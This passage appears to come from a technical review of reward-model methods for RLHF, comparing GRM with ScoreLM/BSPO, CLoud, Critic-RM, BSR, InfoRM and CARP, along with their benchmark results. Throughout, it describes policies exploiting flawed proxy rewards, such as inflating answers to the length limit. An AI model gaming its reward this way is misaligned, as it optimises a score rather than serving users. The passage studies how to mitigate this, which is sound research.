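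No reward model was best for every policy. A GRM checkpoint produced the largest gold increase for three of the four, but its lead for Pythia 1B was well within the variation between runs. GRM's advantage was clearer in the share of the proxy increase that also appeared in the gold reward. This share was larger with either GRM checkpoint for all four policies, as one would expect of a reward model that is harder to exploit. This may be partly because the GRM proxies usually rose less, and proxy gains early in optimization tend to carry over to the gold reward more than later ones. The reward models also differed in training data, and the GRM checkpoints started with much higher RewardBench scores, at 88.4 and 90.9 against 74.5 and 65.4 for the others.

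Human judges gave a much less favourable result. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 policies on open-ended questions with GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. One of their rewards, the 3-billion-parameter GRM, increased strongly with response length, and by step 60 the 3-billion-parameter policy was filling the 1,024-token limit. The trained policy's answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 before training, although the training prompt asked for concise answers.

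GPT-4 gave this policy an average score of 3.99 out of 5, the highest of any trained policy, compared with 3.59 for the untrained model. Human annotators gave the policy 2.55 and the untrained model 3.21, which placed the policy second to last among seven models. The annotators also ranked the responses directly, and the policy had the second-lowest win rate on each of the three datasets, although the overall figure in the same table is slightly higher for the policy than for the untrained model.

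The four annotators co-wrote the paper, which proposes a competing reward model called PrefBERT, but they did not know which model had produced each response. PrefBERT also had an advantage in training because it compares each response with a reference answer, which GRM does not receive. Neither point explains why the policy trained with GRM produced such long answers. The text-generation loss had not removed the length bias that Askell and colleagues hoped such a loss would discourage, and the KL penalty in GRPO did not stop the policy from exploiting that bias.

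GPT-4's disagreement with the annotators also weakens the evidence from GPT-4o's judgments of GRM's original PPO policies. Yang and colleagues do not report how long those policies' responses were, so a preference for longer answers could explain part of the 68% and 73% win rates.

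## Using the retained language-model head when responses are scored

GRM does not use its LM head after training, but some later reward models still use theirs. One design uses the head's token probabilities to detect text unlike the training data. Another uses the LM head to generate a critique of each response before the reward head scores that response.

### Detecting text outside the training data

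Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, assume that a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Their reward model, ScoreLM, has a reward head and the original LM head on one backbone. The LM head learns to predict the text of the preference dataset, so its probabilities show which tokens would be normal there. Write b for this next-token distribution and a_t for the token at position t. The training loss is

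L_ScoreLM = −log σ(r_c − r_r) − α · log b(a_t | x, a_0 … a_(t−1))

averaged over the dataset, with α = 0.01. GRM has the same default α but adds up the loss over a whole response. If ScoreLM's code averages over tokens, as the formula suggests, a 200-token response at 1.5 nats per token contributes 0.015 to the loss, a twentieth of its contribution in GRM.

In the theory, the dataset supports a token if b gives it a nonzero probability. A network's output probabilities are never exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0001. A response is unsupported if any of its tokens has a probability below that.

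To test this rule, they collected the responses that a policy wrote during PPO training and paired each with the original policy's response to the same prompt. They then checked how often the proxy reward model and the gold model preferred the same response. The table gives the percentage agreement in three training runs with different random seeds:

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
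|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 58.1 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 74.8 | 59.0 |

The gap appears in every run, but rare tokens may not be its only cause. Unsupported responses become more common as training continues, when the policy has also been trained longer against the proxy and may exploit more of its errors. Response length also matters, because if one token in 500 falls below the threshold, 18% of 100-token responses contain such a token, compared with 63% of 500-token responses. The rule may therefore partly detect long responses, which reward models often score too highly.

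### A lower value for unsupported tokens

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) applies this rule during reinforcement learning. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward that an unfinished response will eventually earn. The critic's training targets come from a Bellman operator, a rule that calculates the value of an unfinished response from its value one token later. BSPO changes the rule for V_t, the value after token a_t:

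target for V_t = (next reward) + γ · V_(t+1), if b(a_t | earlier text) > 0.0001

target for V_t = −15, otherwise

Here γ is a discount factor, and −15 is meant to be lower than any value a response could otherwise have.

Suppose someone asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and the policy has written "Put the pot on a sunny". The table shows three possible next tokens. The reward model wrongly gives a high score to the nonsensical continuation that begins with "certainly". The advantage, which PPO uses to adjust the policy, is a token's value minus the average value of the policy's options. The example ignores discounting and any KL penalty.

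| Next token | b | Policy's probability | Ordinary value | Ordinary advantage | BSPO value | BSPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| windowsill | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| ledge | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| certainly | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.7 | −15.0 | −15.2 |

Ordinary PPO would make "certainly" more likely and both sensible words less likely, whereas BSPO does the reverse. BSPO also leaves the difference between "windowsill" and "ledge" at 0.5. A KL penalty is less selective because it also discourages moving towards text that the reward model can score reliably.

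Dai and colleagues prove that once a policy has stopped using unsupported tokens, the supported ones keep their ordinary values. They also prove that repeated improvement leads to the policy that is best, according to the reward model, among those that use only supported tokens. A fluent, false answer made of common words still passes the check, and if the reward model overrates it, the policy can exploit the error. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for an unfamiliar prompt there may be no response on which the reward model is reliable.

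### Reinforcement learning results

The main experiments used a gold model based on Llama 3 8B to relabel 30,000 preference pairs for training the proxies. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy was Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO alone, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that caps the proxy reward, and two ways of combining four reward models. One ensemble took the lowest score, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

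BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward rose along with the proxy reward. Most of the other methods overoptimized. At the KL penalty strengths tested, gold reward began to fall at a distance from the starting policy that BSPO could safely exceed. When 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong, every method's gold reward was lower, but BSPO's was still the highest.

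The experiments sampled responses at a temperature of 1.2, which produces rare tokens more often than sampling from the policy's own probabilities. Unsupported text may therefore have been a bigger problem than in ordinary training, which would favour BSPO.

A separate experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preference labels, with GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 training steps, the BSPO policy won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while the policy trained with the lowest-score ensemble won 51.8% and the one trained with PPO alone won 46.8%. BSPO won 56.8% of head-to-head comparisons with the ensemble. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 252 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 3 points, so BSPO's lead over the ensemble is probably real but modest. The experiment had no KL-penalty baseline.

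The baselines in the main experiments also took their rewards from ScoreLM's reward head, so the reward model that PPO alone severely overoptimized had been trained with an auxiliary language-modeling loss. In GRM's PPO experiments, which also had no KL penalty, the gold reward kept rising. The weaker text-prediction loss, the smaller proxies and the higher sampling temperature could all have contributed to the difference. The auxiliary loss did not prevent overoptimization in the main experiments, and BSPO's advantage came from using the LM head's probabilities during policy training.

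### No clear accuracy gain for ScoreLM

ScoreLM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on held-out pairs, at all three sizes and over four repetitions. Dai and colleagues take this as reassurance that one network can do both tasks without losing accuracy. They also cite GRM's finding that the added loss improves generalization, but their comparison provides no support for it.

ScoreLM was trained on only 30,000 pairs, so GRM's in-distribution gain on its smaller dataset would have suggested a visible improvement here. The result is useful because the paper did not present the loss as a way to raise accuracy, so there was little incentive to tune it for that.

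ScoreLM doesn't refute GRM's main claim, which concerns unfamiliar data, because its test pairs came from the same source as its training pairs. The effective weight on text prediction may also have been too small to matter. The base models, which included GPT-2 Large from 2019, were also weaker, so there may have been less worth preserving. ScoreLM and the mixed results of Cheng and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues together show that an auxiliary language-modeling loss does not raise accuracy in every setting.

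### Writing a critique before scoring

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a reward model that uses its LM head to generate a critique of the response. The reward head then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. A plain reward model has to score the response in a single pass through the network.

Training has three stages. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes critiques of the chosen and rejected responses, and the smaller model learns to imitate them. The smaller model then writes its own critiques, which replace the originals. Finally, both heads and the backbone train together on

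L_CLoud = L_reward + λ · L_critique

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss on scores that take the critiques into account, and L_critique is the next-token loss on both critiques. Of the three values tried for λ (0.75, 1 and 1.25), the best was 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

These weights are about a thousand times GRM's effective weight on the summed token loss, but they don't necessarily dominate the reward loss, because in the last stage the model trains on critiques it wrote itself. If those critiques were sampled at the model's own probabilities, the expected gradient of L_critique starts at zero and grows only as reward training changes the model. In that case, the expected loss equals the KL divergence from the model that wrote the critiques, plus a constant. Ankner and colleagues include L_critique to preserve the model's ability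 to write critiques and to prevent overfitting to the scores.

With the same base models and preference data, CLoud scored 4.65 points higher on RewardBench than a plain reward model at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. The gains were smaller when the models selected the best of 16 responses. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, CLoud raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points at 70 billion.

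A reward head evidently has to learn from the kind of critique it will later receive. When CLoud's head was trained on the larger model's critiques instead of the model's own, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 at 70 billion. The drop at 8 billion erased that model's gain over the plain reward model. In best-of-16 selection, the drops were 3.31 and 1.56 points, larger than CLoud's gains at both sizes.

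These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the language-modeling loss. CLoud was trained on the larger model's critiques as well as its preference labels, while the plain model was trained only on the labels. All the weights tested for the critique loss in the last stage were nonzero, so the results don't show what that loss contributes there.

A correct ranking also doesn't require a correct critique. One sample problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, and the rejected response gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model's critique wrongly accepts −1 as "the only valid solution", yet the reward head scores the rejected response at −0.0149 and the correct one at 0.0027. The score can therefore depend on features of the response that the critique doesn't mention, or on cues in the critique other than its stated conclusion.

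Each score requires one generated critique. The published samples are about 300 words long, or roughly 400 tokens, which the model generates one after another, whereas a plain reward model can process an entire response in parallel. Selecting the best of 16 responses would take about 6,400 critique tokens per prompt, possibly more than the responses contain. Averaging the scores from 16 critiques of each response multiplies that number by 16. This averaging raised accuracy only on RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points, and did not improve selection on ArenaHard.

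### Critiques without a larger teacher

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the need for a larger model. Their method, Critic-RM, starts from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and has it write ten critiques per response, each with a grade from 1 to 10. They keep a preference pair only if the chosen response has the higher average grade. The same model then either combines the critiques into summaries, or ranks them and keeps the best two.

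The two losses need different amounts of training. Critique writing improves with repeated exposure to varied examples, whereas reward models tend to overfit after one pass. Yu and colleagues therefore change the weights during training:

L = λ(t) · L_critique + (1 − λ(t)) · L_reward

For the first of two passes over the data, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. Keeping λ constant gave lower accuracy, and so did doing the reward training first.

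They also retrained a plain reward model and CLoud with the same base model and preference pairs. The table gives accuracies in percent. CrossEval, QA Feedback and SHP are the out-of-distribution tests.

| Method | RewardBench | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 86.4 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
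| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 66.2 |

Both versions of Critic-RM beat the plain model on every test, by 1.1 to 4.6 points. CLoud's advantage on RewardBench was 1.2 points, down from 5.84 in its original evaluation. This time the base model was already instruction-tuned and the preference data were different, so the plain model may have had less room for improvement. Critic-RM has to generate a critique for every score, and Yu and colleagues list the longer running time as a limitation. Averaging over 32 critiques raised its RewardBench accuracy by only another 0.5 to 0.9 points.

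*MM-RLHF* (2025) extends the design to models that process images and video. Its loss is the unweighted sum of the critique loss and the Bradley–Terry loss. Human annotators explained their preferences in short notes, but training on these notes did not improve performance significantly, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques. The reward head trains on the expanded critiques to avoid noise from the model's own early attempts. In use, however, it has to rely on the model's own critiques, the same mismatch that reduced CLoud's accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model still outperformed several 72-billion-parameter models on reward benchmarks.

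### Learning from critiques without writing them

A model might benefit from learning to write critiques even if it never writes one when scoring. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, tested this on image editing, where a reward model judges how well an edited image follows an instruction. They train a reward head and an LM head together, then drop the LM head for scoring, as GRM does. The LM head is trained to predict 200,000 critiques written by GPT-5. The loss weights text prediction at 0.7 and preference ranking at 0.3.

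They varied the text while keeping the images, preference labels and architecture the same. These are the accuracies in percent on two image benchmarks:

| Text in the language-modeling loss | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques shuffled between samples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without seeing the assigned score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
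| Critiques written with the assigned score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Image descriptions, which contain no judgement, produced about half of the full gain on both benchmarks, and critiques that matched the sample produced the rest. The model generated no text at scoring time, so the whole improvement came from training. Part of the gain from CLoud and Critic-RM may also come from training, although this experiment used images and a different kind of base model.

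The result with shuffled critiques doesn't rule out a benefit from a small loss on neutral text, though it seems to conflict with GRM's experiment on pretraining text, in which unrelated passages produced most of the gain. A shuffled critique is false about the image it accompanies, so predicting it teaches the backbone to disregard what the image shows, whereas a passage from a book contains no claim about the response being scored. The weight on text prediction was also far higher than in GRM, which would make unsuitable text more harmful.

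Yang, Long and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. It was 91.8 for their model and 46.9 for the one trained only on rankings. The difference fits their view that critiques prevent the backbone from relying on a few shallow features. Because both models were retrained, it does not show that the hidden states stayed close to their pretrained values.

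### When a critique is worth its cost

Another way to save computation is to write a critique only for difficult comparisons. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without a separate reward head. Like GRAM, its model uses the LM head to choose between two responses by predicting "A" or "B". If the two probabilities are close and too much probability goes to other tokens, the model writes its reasoning before deciding.

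An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 77.6% on three benchmarks when it answered immediately and 84.2% when it reasoned every time. Mixing the two strategies reached 84.3% with 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. Token use fell by 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions, so selective reasoning saves few tokens when most comparisons are difficult.

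Reward models can also reach this accuracy without written reasoning. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that models that critique before scoring do not consistently beat scalar reward models, and that small reasoning models can do worse than weak scalar ones. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the Skywork reward model built on the same Qwen3 base averaged 83.2% without generating any text. It was slightly ahead on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and the reasoning model led only on *RM-Bench*, by 87.9% to 82.6%. However, Skywork's models relied on millions of preference pairs, while the reasoning model trained on 20,000 examples.

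## Constraining hidden states without a text-generation loss

GRM's added loss might help because it keeps the backbone able to generate text, or because any sensible limit on the hidden states would help. Comparing GRM with methods that constrain a reward model without text prediction can show which explanation is right. If those methods work as well as GRM, generative ability is probably not what matters. Since 2024, researchers have tried penalizing the size of the scores, restricting the information that reaches the reward head, and adding auxiliary tasks other than text generation. Only one team compared its method directly with GRM.

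### Limiting the scale of the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the geometry of a linear reward head. The score is the product of two vector lengths (norms) and the cosine of the angle ψ between the vectors:

r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

Across several base models, the norm of the head's weights w started near 1 and stayed there. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected scores grows, so with ‖w‖ fixed, training has to move the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew steadily, and so did its spread. Hong and colleagues argue that excessive spread in the hidden-state norms is the main reason reward models fail on new data. An unfamiliar response can get an extreme score just because its hidden state has an unusually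 large norm.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds a penalty on the average of all the scores in a training batch:

L = L_reward + λ · (mean score in the batch)²

This formula doesn't quite match their explanation of it. They describe a penalty that restrains each extreme score, and the gradient they print is proportional to a response's own score. That gradient belongs to the mean of the squared scores, not the square of the mean. For a pair scored 10 and −10, the squared mean is 0 and the mean square is 100. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the printed penalty equals

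μ² + Var(average score of a pair) / B

where μ is the overall mean score. It would centre the scores and make different prompts' averages more alike, but would not directly limit the margin within a pair. A developer should check which version the released code uses.

Hong and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 response pairs labelled by ArmoRM, the gold model. The hardest test paired new prompts with responses from models absent from the training data. They measured Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. BSR raised τ by 0.001 to 0.024, or at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

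They tried three other changes to the loss. Capping the margin that the loss rewards did better than the plain loss on some tests and worse on others. Pushing the scores of chosen and rejected responses further apart lowered performance on every test, which fits their account. Dividing each margin by the size of its two scores, which removes scale from the loss, also lowered performance on every test. This suggests that the spread of the norms isn't the whole problem, since removing scale should then have helped.

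The effect of BSR is clearer on *RM-Bench*, whose hard comparisons give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. These are accuracies in percent for 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on about 80,000 Skywork pairs:

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

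The penalty made the model rely less on style but left its overall accuracy unchanged. GRM had a similar effect on the same benchmark, losing 3.0 points on easy comparisons and gaining 5.3 on hard ones relative to FsfairX. At λ = 0.001, BSR lost 3.4 and gained 4.3. A reward model can therefore become less dependent on style without being trained to predict text. The model in the first row is Skywork's released checkpoint, so other training differences may contribute to its gap from the rest, but they can't explain the trend across the three BSR models. BSR did not match GRM's small overall gain.

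A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the BSR model (λ = 0.001) wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the Skywork checkpoint. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the Skywork-trained policy, a difference that could be noise. Hong and colleagues cite GRM but did not test it. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) also studies how the distance between hidden states affects Bradley–Terry updates and proposes a normalization scheme called NormBT.

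### Passing less information to the reward head

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove everything that doesn't help predict preferences, whereas GRM preserves information that helps predict text.

InfoRM puts an information bottleneck between the backbone and the score. For each response, an added layer computes a mean μ and a spread s for every dimension of a new vector z. The model draws z = μ + s · ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and a small network turns z into a score. The loss is

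L = −log σ(r(z_c) − r(z_r)) + β · [KL(z_c) + KL(z_r)]

where each KL term measures how far the distribution of z is from pure standard noise. For one dimension it is

KL = ½ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and s = 1 has zero KL penalty and carries no information about the response, while one with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3 nats. Training keeps a dimension informative only if that information lowers the preference loss by more than β times the dimension's KL penalty.

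In the main simulations, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and the proxies were Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Late in PPO training, the gold reward fell with a standard proxy but kept rising with InfoRM, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. The models are small and old by current standards, and the experiments predate GRM, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

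Later work has concentrated on detecting overoptimization. Miao and colleagues noticed that when a policy begins to exploit the reward model, many of its responses become outliers in the space of z. They proposed an index of this separation that developers could use to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps the same loss and continues work on detecting and preventing reward hacking.

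InfoRM and GRM are compatible in principle, because the backbone could keep rich features while the bottleneck passes on only a few of them. But InfoRM's loss has no term that preserves the model's ability to generate text. If InfoRM's results hold for larger models, a reward model can resist overoptimization without such a term.

### Predicting attribute ratings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, published at ICLR 2026, replace text generation with a different auxiliary task. Their model has two linear heads on the same final hidden state h. One gives the usual preference score. The other predicts a vector a of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity:

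L = L_reward + ‖W h − a‖²

Here W is the second head's weight matrix, and the two losses have equal weight by default. Unlike GRM's text-generation loss, the rating loss directly trains the vector that the reward head uses. Each response also has several ratings, so the model can learn that an answer is correct but long-winded. The preference and rating losses can use different prompts and responses. A developer can score responses with only the preference head, as in the results below.

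Zhang and colleagues argue that a second task always adds information about the shared parameters, which makes the estimated reward more precise. Their proof adds up the two tasks' Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data determine a model's parameters. The same sum would apply if the second task were next-token prediction, so the proof is not a reason to prefer ratings to text. The proof also assumes that one backbone can be ideal for both tasks.

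The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of this joint model and GRM. GRM appears twice because some of the figures Zhang and colleagues print differ from those Yang and colleagues reported for the SFT version. The RewardBench rows use GRM's linear head.

| Base model, training pairs | Test | Plain | GRM, as printed in 2025 | GRM, original report | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 76.0 |
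| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 68.2 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 75.1 | 78.7 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | RewardBench | 64.2 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
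| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | RewardBench | 68.5 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 77.8 |

The joint model matches or beats GRM in every comparison that uses the GRM figures printed in 2025. When compared with GRM's original figures, it scores lower on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs and on RewardBench with Mistral and 40,000 pairs, and it ties on MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues say they took the RewardBench scores from the GRM paper, so those scores may differ because they came from an earlier version of it. The joint model's most reliable gains are in-distribution, where it scores 2.8 and 1.4 points above the original GRM figures. The two methods are about equally accurate out of distribution, so GRM's accuracy there doesn't seem to depend on text generation specifically.

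However, the comparison isn't well controlled. The joint model also learned from rated responses that GRM never saw, either 20,000 from HelpSteer2 rated by humans or 240,000 from UltraFeedback rated by GPT models. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, half that of Yang and colleagues' models. Most of the plain model's scores match those in the original GRM paper to the decimal, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied them too. A plain model trained at the lower rate might have scored higher than the one in the table.

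A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model used UltraFeedback for both losses, which isolates the value of the ratings more cleanly. The joint model averaged 56.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.9% for a plain model trained on preferences derived from the same dataset. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to only about chance level (49.6%).

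### Retesting GRM under optimization

Zhang and colleagues also repeated GRM's optimization experiments with the same gold model and policy and no KL penalty. They report less favourable results for GRM than Yang and colleagues did. When the proxies were trained on Unified-Feedback, GRM's gold score rose quickly during PPO and then declined, whereas in the original experiments it kept rising. In best-of-n selection with Gemma proxies, GRM's score rose slowly and levelled off. The joint model's gold score rose throughout both tests.

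They then trained the proxies on Skywork preference data, so that the Unified-Feedback prompts used for optimization were unfamiliar. With Gemma proxies, GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n selection as n increased. With Mistral proxies, neither GRM nor the plain model showed clear overoptimization, although the joint model still scored higher. These proxies learned only from ratings of responses already in the preference data, so the joint model's advantage there cannot come from new text.

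GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 500 prompts. With 40,000 preference pairs, the joint model's policy beat GRM's in 69.5% of comparisons and the plain model's in 75.7%. With 400,000 pairs, the figures were 65.7% and 71.3%. If these preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, GRM's policy would beat the plain model's in about 57% or 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. Yang and colleagues' results imply 72% and 78%. GRM's advantage under optimization may therefore be real but smaller than first reported.

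GRM is also sensitive to its loss weight. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on 40,000 pairs with weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, its RewardBench average ranged from about 45% to 65% and was always below the plain model's. They conclude that text generation conflicts with reward learning and makes training unstable.

The poor results at the three larger weights are unsurprising, because Yang and colleagues had already found 0.1 too high. The result at 0.01 matters more, because that is GRM's default. At that weight, Zhang and colleagues' own run scored below the plain model, but the GRM scores in their main table are well above it. They don't explain the conflict, which could come from a difference in learning rate or in whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens.

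### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use an auxiliary task that infers the user's request from the answer. This should be possible if the answer addresses what the user wanted. Their method, CARP, measures how well the request can be inferred and uses the result to adjust the preference loss.

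CARP first trains a decoder, which then stays fixed:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them generated by large language models. The answers to a prompt differ in style but share its intent.
2. Convert each answer into a sparse vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a hidden state using a small number of active features, here 192.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's own hidden state, taken from the 14th layer of Llama 3 8B, from this vector.

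The squared prediction error e is low when the answer matches the prompt. CARP adds the difference between the two answers' errors to the score margin:

L = −log σ( r_c − r_r + k · (e_c − e_r) )

If the chosen answer matches the prompt better than the rejected one, e_c is below e_r, so the added term is negative and the reward model needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. If the chosen answer matches less well, the term is positive and the pair has less influence on training. CARP therefore changes each pair's influence but does not directly constrain the hidden states.

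The printed constants make this adjustment very strong. With k = 64,000 for the larger model, an error difference of 0.0001 shifts the margin by 6.4. For two answers with equal scores, the gradient's strength would then be 0.998 if the label agrees with the decoder and 0.002 if it disagrees. If differences of this size are common, CARP mostly determines which pairs the model learns from. The term applies only in the second of two passes over the data, which limits its effect.

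The decoder seems to measure something other than preference. Its error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of comparisons, but it separated chosen from rejected answers no better than chance. Lu and colleagues prove that the error depends little on style, provided that style is independent of the prompt. That assumption holds only roughly, because a request for an essay calls for a long answer.

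They trained Gemma 2 reward models on 70,000 pairs and compared CARP with a plain model and with RRM, which adds artificial training pairs to weaken shortcuts. These are RewardBench accuracies in percent:

| Model | Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Plain | 97.8 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 75.5 |
| 2B | RRM | 96.4 | 57.2 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
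| 2B | CARP | 96.9 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| 9B | Plain | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| 9B | RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
| 9B | CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

CARP gained 1.1 points with the smaller model and 2.3 with the larger one. The headline gain of 3.6 points comes from an average weighted by the number of test pairs. As with GRM, much of the improvement is in reasoning. Safety accuracy fell at both sizes, probably because a refusal matches a harmful request less well than a compliant answer does. Lu and colleagues turn the adjustment off when the chosen answer's error is much higher, but this only partly solved the problem. They also report results for the best-performing k, which slightly favours CARP.

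When the 9-billion-parameter model chose the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the ordinary win rate at 41.0%. Lu and colleagues did not test GRM or train a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Costs and possible combinations

None of these methods needs more than one reward model at scoring time, but their training requirements differ:

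| Method | Extra data | Extra computation in training |
|---|---|---|
| GRM with SFT loss | None | One LM-head pass per pair |
| BSR | None | One average per batch |
| InfoRM | None | A small added layer |
| Attribute ratings | 20,000 or 240,000 rated responses | Full passes over the rated responses |
| CARP | 20,000 prompts and 60,000 generated answers | Under one GPU-hour for the decoder, plus a Llama 3 8B pass over every training response |

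Adding HelpSteer2 to a set of 40,000 preference pairs means one rated response for every four responses in the pairs, so computation rises by roughly a quarter if training uses each response equally often. Collecting the ratings costs more than the added computation. Zhang and colleagues describe HelpSteer2's human annotation as hard to scale, and ratings from language models can carry those models' biases. BSR is by far the cheapest option, but its measured accuracy gains are also the smallest.

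None of the four teams combined its method with a text-generation loss, so it is unknown whether the gains would add up. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that models which output only a score still often generalize unreliably, so there is room for improvement. GRM and BSR may overlap, because both seem to reduce reliance on style. GRM and attribute ratings look more complementary. With Gemma and 40,000 pairs, the joint model gained 14.9 points on RewardBench's safety category and GRM with a linear head gained nothing, but GRM gained far more on reasoning. A developer could test this by training four models on the same data: a plain one, one with each added loss alone, and one with both.
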